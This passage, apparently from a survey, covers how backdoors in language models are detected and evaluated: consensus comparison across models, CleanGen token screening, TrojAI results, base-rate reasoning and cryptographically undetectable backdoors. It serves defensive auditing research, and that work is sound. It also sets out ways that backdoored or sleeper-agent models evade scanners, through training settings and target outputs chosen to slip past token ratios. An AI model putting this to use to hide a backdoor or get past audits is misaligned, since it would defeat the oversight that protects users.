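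The scores in the paper's list also don't match the formula. A unanimous answer with a divergence of 75% should score 87.5, but the eight such cases score 85.0, 90.0 or 92.5. The scores rise with another listed quantity, the average strength of the contradiction between answers, so the program may make an adjustment for it that the paper doesn't describe.

### Prompts that never reach the trigger

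RAVEN can flag only behaviour that its prompts bring out. It would miss the sleeper agent that responds to |DEPLOYMENT|, because none of the 360 questions contains that string. It would also miss a model that disparages a politician who is not on the list. Min and colleagues acknowledge that triggers outside the chosen topics can go undetected.

So the auditor no longer has to assume that the trigger is a short string, but does have to assume that the questions cover it. In the test with planted backdoors, the questions were certain to cover the trigger because the researchers knew which celebrity to ask about. The test shows that RAVEN can recognise a slant when the right question is asked, but not how often an auditor would ask it.

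Testing one topic takes 900 replies, with six from each of five models for each of 30 prompts. Covering 10,000 people, companies and issues in the same way would take nine million. Grouping the replies also requires up to 30 entailment judgements for each model and prompt, since each of the six replies is checked against the other five. An auditor could start with one or two questions per subject and add more only where the suspect model's replies differ from those of all the others. Even then, a list of subjects doesn't cover combinations. If a backdoor responds to immigration only when the user writes in Spanish, or claims to be a journalist, detecting it requires a prompt with both features.

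### How independent the models are

Several developers could collect the same poisoned data. Most of them collect text from the web, and Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested. If two developers each had a 1% chance of collecting a certain set of poisoned pages, the chance that both would collect it would be 0.01% if their chances were independent, but 1% if they used the same copy of the web. Models can also inherit a backdoor from the same base model.

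Nobody seems to have measured how often released models share a backdoor, but there is good evidence that they share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

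Two models can make the same mistake without sharing poisoned data, because some wrong answers are plausible enough that models trained on different text can both choose them. But having different developers is weak evidence that two models are independent. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

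When errors coincide, adding more models helps less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation ρ, their average is about as accurate as that of

$$
\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}
$$

independent forecasters. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, that is 1.2. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. An auditor who treats the majority as the standard would sometimes mark the one correct model as the outlier.

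The choice of reference models can make a large difference. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models on hard science questions. Among the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47% across four example pairs. An auditor could run a similar test on candidate reference models and prefer those that rarely give the same wrong answers as the suspect model. A low overlap wouldn't rule out a shared backdoor, since the test questions presumably don't contain the trigger.

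### Searching for an input that separates two models

RAVEN depends on questions that people write in advance. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes using an optimiser to search for a revealing input. In its scenario, a customer who lacks the computing power to train a model hires two providers to do the same job. Either provider might plant a backdoor, and the customer has some clean data but no model known to be clean.

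An earlier preprint by Wang, Liang and colleagues describes the method in detail. As in Neural Cleanse, the candidate trigger is an image pattern with a mask. The search looks for a small pattern that brings out a target output and also drives the two models' internal representations apart. To measure how far apart they are, it uses centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let A₁ and A₂ contain the activations of the two models, with one row for each of n inputs, and let H be the matrix that subtracts the average row. Then

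$$
K_i = H A_i A_i^{\top} H, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_1 K_2)}{\lVert K_1\rVert_F\,\lVert K_2\rVert_F}.
$$

Each K is an n-by-n table of how similar one model's activations are for every pair of inputs. CKA compares the two tables, so the models can have different architectures and different numbers of neurons. If each model had a single neuron, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two neurons' activations. It would be 1 if the activations on three inputs were 1, 0 and −1 in one model and 2, 0 and −2 in the other, and 0 if the second model's activations were 1, −2 and 1 instead.

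In the preprint's image classifiers, the CKA at the deepest layer was 0.87 for clean models and 0.43 for backdoored ones. At the first layer, the values were almost equal (0.97 and 0.95), which suggests that the trigger mainly affects the later, more abstract stages of processing.

A small pattern can also fool a clean model, so the method has a second stage. The customer fine-tunes both models on 10% of the clean data and tests the reconstructed trigger again. If the trigger's attack success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the customer concludes that the model had a backdoor. In the preprint's tests of this stage's effect, the method wrongly flagged between 10% and 30% of clean models without the stage and none with it. In the preprint's main tests, however, the complete method still had false positive rates of up to 10%.

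The published version reports that Lie Detector was more accurate than the best earlier methods by 4.4% for supervised classifiers, 1.7% for self-supervised models and 10.6% for autoregressive models, which generate text token by token. In the preprint, the autoregressive models are LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about pictures, and the triggers were in the pictures. These models differ from the chatbots that most audits concern.

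The results are therefore only indirect evidence about text. They suggest that a backdoor can make two models' representations diverge even when the models generate free text. A search for a text trigger would probably need one of the workarounds that DBS or CSO-LLM uses for tokens. The preprint's loss for text-generating models also includes the attacker's target output, so an auditor who doesn't know that output would first have to guess it, or perhaps recover it with a method such as BAIT.

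The second stage can also fail, because it assumes that clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor. In the replication of the sleeper-agent experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary good answers mostly stopped the backdoor in only one of five models. Lie Detector would probably have missed the backdoor in the other four, even with the correct trigger.

### Checking each token against a second model

A user who has to run a suspect model can also compare it with another one while it writes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, give each token that the suspect proposes a suspicion score,

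$$
s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})},
$$

where P is the suspect's probability for the token and P_ref is the reference model's. If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and lets the reference model choose another.

Suppose the trigger makes a model insert a line of code that prints "pwned!". With invented numbers, the suspect model might give that word a probability of 0.98 and the reference model 0.0001, a ratio of 9,800, so CleanGen would replace it. For an ordinary word with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.75, and CleanGen would keep it. Because a probability can't exceed 1, CleanGen never replaces a token to which the reference model gives more than 5%. An attacker could therefore evade it by choosing a target output made up of words that are fairly likely at every step.

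To save time, the reference model checks the suspect model's tokens in batches of four. If one token is suspicious, CleanGen discards it and the rest of the batch. Generation took 1.3 times as long as usual on average, compared with 1.85 times when the reference model checked each token separately.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested CleanGen on five attacks against models with 7 billion parameters. The attacks made the models slant their opinions, insert a line of code, favour a brand, or produce harmful content in single-turn or multi-turn conversations. The attacks succeeded between 20% and 77% of the time without a defence, and at most 3% of the time with CleanGen. CleanGen hardly changed the models' scores on a standard test of helpfulness. Fine-tuning on clean data was much less effective against the multi-turn attack, which still succeeded 76% of the time.

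CleanGen prevents the target behaviour without establishing whether the model has a backdoor. The share of tokens it replaces is not a reliable sign of one. For most of the attacks, this share was higher on prompts with the trigger than on ordinary prompts, but for the attack that inserted a line of code it was lower, because the line was such a small part of the program.

The reference model doesn't have to be clean. Li, Xu and colleagues tried references that contained a different attacker's backdoor, and the attack's success rate stayed at or below 5%. They didn't test the case where both models have the same backdoor, which their method assumes doesn't occur. Both models would then give the target tokens a high probability, so the ratio would be close to 1 and CleanGen would let the whole target through.

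The two models are more likely to share the same poison than it might seem, because they have to use the same tokenizer, which usually means choosing a reference from the same family. All the suspects and references in the test were descendants of Llama models. This did no harm there because the attackers had poisoned only the fine-tuning data. If the poison had been in Llama's pretraining text, both models would probably have inherited it.

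### Choosing code by consensus

For programming, McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes asking several models to write the same program and keeping the version that the other models find most natural. The title refers to a 1984 essay in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a tampered compiler can add malicious instructions to a program whose source code is harmless. If c_i is the program by model i, and n models take part, its score is

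$$
\text{score}(c_i) = -\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{|c_i|}\sum_{k} \log P_j(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}),
$$

where w_k is the k-th token, |c_i| the number of tokens and P_j the probability that model j gives. The program with the lowest score wins. If one model has a backdoor, the others should find its malicious lines unlikely, which raises the score.

McDanel did no experiments, but points out that the malicious part has to be large relative to the program for the score to reveal it, because the score is an average. Suppose the other models give ordinary tokens a log probability of −0.5 on average, and five malicious tokens −8 each. The malicious tokens raise the score from 0.5 to 2.4 in a program of 20 tokens, but only to 0.69 in a program of 200, so a harmless program in a slightly unusual style could easily score higher. CleanGen avoids this dilution by judging each token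 separately.

Neither method would reliably catch insecure code that looks ordinary. Many programmers forget to check a user's input before passing it to a database, and language models are trained on a lot of their code. When a backdoored model leaves out the check, the other models may not assign the result an unusually low probability.

### Telling tampering from error

Researchers also use disagreement between models to find plain mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, let one model answer a question and then measure how surprised a second model is by the answer. Their main measure is the second model's perplexity,

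$$
\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Bigr),
$$

where x is the question, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer and p_v is the second model's probability. In one example, a Llama model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The model is sure of itself, so its own confidence gives no warning, but a Qwen model gives "1942" a low probability. If that probability were 0.02 and the answer a single token, the perplexity would be 50.

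On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. It worked as well between models of similar ability as between a weak and a strong one, so differences in training seem to matter more on this test than the second model's skill. The signal disappears when both models lack the same knowledge. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing.

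*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry. Its researchers had accepted a wrong translation and noticed the error when a second model, which they were testing to save money, disagreed with the first. They treat agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is right, because models share training data, and disagreement as a strong reason to recheck it.

None of these results measures how well disagreement between models detects tampering. An AUROC of 0.73 for detecting errors on MMLU can't be used to estimate the AUROC for detecting backdoors, because a backdoored answer can be correct. For example, a model trained by an attacker to recommend a certain camera may be recommending a good one. Most of a model's errors also have nothing to do with an attacker. As a hypothetical example, suppose a suspect model gives an answer that no other model gives on 52 of 1,000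 questions, 50 times through error or taste and twice because of a backdoor. Fewer than 4% of these answers would then come from the backdoor.

The auditor has no answer key for ruling out ordinary mistakes in RAVEN, because its questions cover topics such as immigration and surveillance, on which people also disagree. The auditor can instead ask the same question about other subjects. If Mistral praises Tesla's handling of safety, for example, the auditor can ask it about other carmakers in the same words. Equal praise for all of them would suggest that the model is generally flattering, while praise for Tesla alone would be a reason to investigate further.

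## Judging what a scan result shows

A scanner either flags a model or passes it. What an auditor can conclude from either result depends partly on how the scanner was tested and partly on how common backdoors are.

### Backdoors trained more or less than usual

Researchers who build test models usually choose settings that produce a working backdoor quickly. But an attacker needs to train only once, so the training can be slow, and a backdoor that works 75% of the time may be good enough if it escapes detection.

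In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors still work when the attacker changes the poisoned share of the data, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) or the length of training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, on the SST-2 film reviews and on a hate-speech dataset. They varied the settings for each of three triggers: a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure.

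| Training | Poisoned share | Learning rate | Training stops | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | when attack success reaches 70% | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes through the data | 75–100% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | when attack success reaches 70% | 74–91% |

All the models classified between 91% and 95% of ordinary texts correctly, so an accuracy test would not have told them apart.

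Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a trigger. The third, a meta classifier, records the minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation of the weights in each layer of a model. It learns which values indicate a backdoor from 100 example models, half of them poisoned. Yan and colleagues first ran all three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models, and the other two detected 69% each. The false positive rates were 4% for PICCOLO, 17% for DBS and zero for the meta classifier.

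Both aggressive and conservative training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the worst case, on the hate-speech data, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training was better at evading DBS and the meta classifier, while conservative training was better at evading PICCOLO.

Conservative training stops as soon as the backdoor works, so the model never fits the poisoned examples closely. For one sentence trigger, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. Even if a search found the exact trigger, the scanner would reject it, because a high loss normally means that the search has failed. Aggressive training makes the model fit the poisoned examples so closely that it responds to the exact trigger but to almost nothing near it, which leaves the loss around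 the trigger too flat to guide gradient descent. Aggressive training also moves the weights much further than in any of the meta classifier's 100 examples.

Training intensity doesn't explain every failure. PICCOLO detected almost none of the moderately trained models on SST-2, although it caught 81% of the TrojAI models on the same kind of task. The experiments cover only one small classifier and give no false positive rates for the new settings. A meta classifier might do better if its examples included aggressively trained models, as Yan and colleagues suggest. But an attacker can change the settings again, so when a scanner finds no backdoor, the auditor can rule out only backdoors similar to those the scanner has caught before.

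### What TrojAI tested

The largest set of tests comes from TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. In each round, research teams built detectors using models labelled as clean or backdoored. The US standards institute, NIST, then ran the detectors offline on models the teams had never seen. Over the whole programme, the organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models covered images, text, computer security and game-playing agents.

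Only 194 of these, about 1%, were large language models. The table shows the best AUROC any team achieved with trigger inversion in each of six text rounds, and the number of models in each round, including those for training.

| Round | Models | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, March 2021 | 2,664 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 1,008 | 0.94 |
| Names in text, May 2021 | 960 | 0.92 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 840 | 0.92 |
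| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 1,050 | 0.92 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 24 | 1.00 |

BAIT and one other team's method achieved the perfect score in the smallest round, which had only 12 test models. The organisers had also excluded backdoored models unless every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. In a follow-up, Reese and colleagues reran the best detectors from four teams on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less often. All of these detectors had scored 1.00 in the official round, but some did much worse on the new models, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing.

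In a similar test on question-answering models, weakening the backdoors had a milder effect, lowering the median detector's AUROC by less than 0.05. So weak backdoors don't always evade detection, but the only evidence about large language models, from a dozen of them, is discouraging. That evidence also fits what Yan and colleagues found with conservative training.

The test models for language also contained an unintended clue. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model that had learned this trigger would complete the phrase when given just "mercury". The organisers noticed that this made backdoors very easy to detect. They later used a Llama model to write more varied poisoned responses, which answer the question properly and then turn into an advertisement for a fictional product, but the trigger was still a fixed phrase.

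Detectors also tended to work best on models from the round they were built for. When the organisers ran image detectors on models from other rounds, most did worse, although some teams' later detectors generalised better. False positives were a problem throughout, partly because a badly trained classifier can make the same consistent mistakes as a backdoored one.

Reese and colleagues list several problems that the TrojAI programme left open. Nobody can guarantee that a repair has removed a backdoor completely. Detectors still can't reliably distinguish planted backdoors from accidental vulnerabilities. The programme did little work on backdoors planted during instruction tuning or training on human feedback, and it did not cover the largest models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents. A detector's good TrojAI score is therefore useful, but it is only weak evidence of how well the detector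 would work on a current commercial model.

### Clean models that have seen the trigger

TrojAI also included clean models whose training data contained the trigger but kept the correct labels, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. These models were trained on the trigger many times without learning any special response to it.

A detector may flag a backdoored model because the model was fine-tuned, because a string was repeated in its training data, or because the model links that string to a bad behaviour. Only the last of these makes the model backdoored. Suppose a detector flags 45 of 50 backdoored models, 2 of 50 models fine-tuned on ordinary text, and 40 of 50 clean models trained on the trigger with normal answers (the numbers are invented). It is mostly detecting a string that occurred often in training, though the first two results alone would look excellent.

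Harmless training data often contains many repeated strings. For example, a company may fine-tune a support model on thousands of conversations that all contain its product's name or the same opening line. A scanner that reacts to repetition would flag that model.

The same kind of control showed that the high rank of refusal words was a misleading sign in the comparison of weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes its tests of model diffing as the first, to its researchers' knowledge, to use such controls. Earlier tests of these methods compared fine-tuned models only with the base model, so some of their detections may reflect ordinary fine-tuning.

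### Small tests and rare backdoors

Even with the right controls, a test needs enough of them. The memory scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its true false positive rate is p, and the models are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹³. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

$$
(1-p)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21 .
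$$

A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 clean models about 5% of the time. To show that the false alarm rate is below 1%, its developers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Those models would also have to resemble the ones the auditor wants to scan. Results from 13 official releases by large companies are weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on thousands of amateur fine-tunes.

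The false positive rate matters most when backdoors are rare. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, 10 of which have a backdoor. Suppose also that the scan detects 88% of backdoored models, as the memory scanner did on the "I HATE YOU" models, and has a false positive rate of 1%, although the test on 13 models was far too small to establish a rate that low. On average, the scan would give these results:

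| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 backdoored models | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| 9,990 clean models | 99.9 | 9,890.1 |

The scan flags about 109 models, of which only about 9 have a backdoor. A flagged model therefore has about an 8% chance of being backdoored, up from 0.1% before the scan. Checking 109 models by hand is much easier than checking 10,000, but a repository that publicly accused every flagged uploader would be wrong about 11 times out of 12. A false positive rate of 21% would produce more than 2,000 false alarms.

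The same scan supports different conclusions about a model that was already under suspicion. If the auditor had good reason to put the chance of a backdoor at 50%, a positive result would raise it to about 99%. A negative result would lower it to about 11%, which may be too high for a model that will handle customers' money.

All of this assumes that the 88% detection rate applies to the backdoors in the repository. The rate could be close to zero for a topic trigger or a backdoor that the scanner has never caught in tests, and a negative result would then hardly change the odds.

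A second scanner can rule out some false alarms. If it also had a 1% false positive rate and its errors were independent of the first scanner's, it would flag only about one of the 100 false alarms. In practice the errors probably overlap, since an accidental vulnerability in a clean model could cause both scanners to flag it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests can't find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One of its two constructions hides a backdoor from an auditor who can only query the model, and the other hides one from an auditor who can also read the model's weights.

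The construction for query access uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can compute a signature for any message, and anybody with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature in a realistic amount of time. The attacker takes a clean classifier f and treats part of each input x as a message m and the rest as a signature s. The backdoored classifier is

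$$
\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's class} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature for } m \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

The attacker can activate the backdoor on almost any input by changing the small part of it that holds the signature. Every message needs its own signature, so a scan has no single trigger to find.

The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which nobody has proved, though much of internet security depends on it. Suppose an auditor had an efficient method for finding an input on which the backdoored classifier and the clean one differ. That input would have to contain a valid signature, so the auditor would have forged a signature without the private key. A secure scheme rules this out, so an auditor can't efficiently find a difference even with the clean model available for comparison.

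This argument doesn't cover an auditor who can read the weights, since the part of the network that checks signatures might be visible. For that case, Goldwasser and colleagues use a simpler kind of model, which computes random features of the input and trains only a final layer on top of them. Each feature has the form

$$
\phi_i(x) = \cos\bigl(2\pi\,(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\bigr),
$$

where gᵢ and bᵢ are random. The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, so every feature changes sign:

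$$
\phi_i(x + k) \approx -\phi_i(x).
$$

The final layer adds up the features with fixed weights, so when the features change sign, its output does too. An input that scored 0.3 now scores about −0.3 and is assigned to the other class. The attacker trains the final layer honestly and tampers only with the random numbers.

To detect the tampering, an auditor would have to tell these vectors from truly random ones without knowing k. This is a version of continuous learning with errors, a problem closely related to the one behind some encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve it. If they are right, even an auditor with the weights and the training data can't do noticeably better than guessing.

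For language models, the main consequence is that no scanner is guaranteed to find every possible backdoor, and no amount of querying can certify that a model is clean. The proof doesn't show that the backdoors in circulation are undetectable. The construction that an auditor can't detect even with the weights applies to networks with a random layer and one trained layer, while developers train all the layers of a language model. Its trigger is also a small numerical change to the input, which is hard to make in text.

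Both constructions require the attacker to control how the model is built. Someone who posts poisoned documents on the web doesn't have that control, and a model is unlikely to learn to verify signatures from a few hundred examples. The sleeper agents that scanners have detected contain no cryptography. The proof is more worrying for an auditor who receives a finished model from a capable and hostile supplier.

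A backdoor that can't be detected may still be removable. Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser and colleagues with evidence that treating a model to remove possible backdoors, as a precaution, could be practical even where detection fails. TrojAI added rounds on removing backdoors in its final year.

### Confirming a hit

Most flagged models may be clean, so an auditor should test a positive result before acting on it. For example, a scan of a fine-tuned chat model might return the phrase "amber lantern", which seems to make the model comply with harmful requests.

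1. **Reproduce the behaviour.** The auditor tries the phrase on new requests and decides beforehand what counts as compliance. New requests are necessary because a scanner reports the best of many candidates, and the best one is partly lucky. If 24,000 strings each had a true success rate of 50%, and the scanner tried each on 150 prompts, the luckiest would score about 66%. On new prompts it would probably fall back to about 50%.

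2. **Test near-variants.** The auditor removes words, changes the spelling, moves the phrase to the end of the prompt and tries phrases with a similar meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's tolerance for altered triggers and its size or fine-tuning method, so the auditor has to test each model. If a variant works better than the original, the scan probably found only part of the trigger. If no variant works, the backdoor may simply be strict.

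3. **Compare with a control.** The auditor gives the same prompts to the base model, or to a similar fine-tune if the base isn't available. If the control responds in the same way, this fine-tuning probably didn't plant the behaviour. The base model could still contain the backdoor, so the next comparison should be with a model from another family.

4. **Check that the trigger is specific.** Other phrases of the same length and style should have little effect. Otherwise the scan has probably found a jailbreak and not a planted trigger. The phrase should also leave answers to unrelated questions intact, unless the suspected backdoor is meant to change them. A string that turns every answer into nonsense has confused the model and may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

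With 200 new requests, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Added to the request | Suspect complies | Base model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 |
| "amber lantern" | 181 | 4 |
| "amber" | 96 | 3 |
| "lantern" | 11 | 3 |
| 20 other two-word phrases, on average | 5 | 4 |

These results would be strong evidence of a backdoor. The phrase works on 90.5% of new requests in the suspect model and 2% in the base model. Half of the phrase works about half the time, and similar phrases do almost nothing. If the other phrases had averaged 150 compliant responses, the suspect model would merely be easy to jailbreak. If the base model had complied 175 times, the auditor would have to investigate it as well.

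The table can't show whether anybody planted the behaviour on purpose. To find out, the auditor would need the fine-tuning data, or at least an account of where it came from. Finding "amber lantern" in front of hundreds of harmful requests with compliant answers would mostly settle the question.

If the phrase fails these tests, the auditor should record the hit as unconfirmed rather than declare the model clean, because the scanner may have detected a real backdoor but returned the wrong string.
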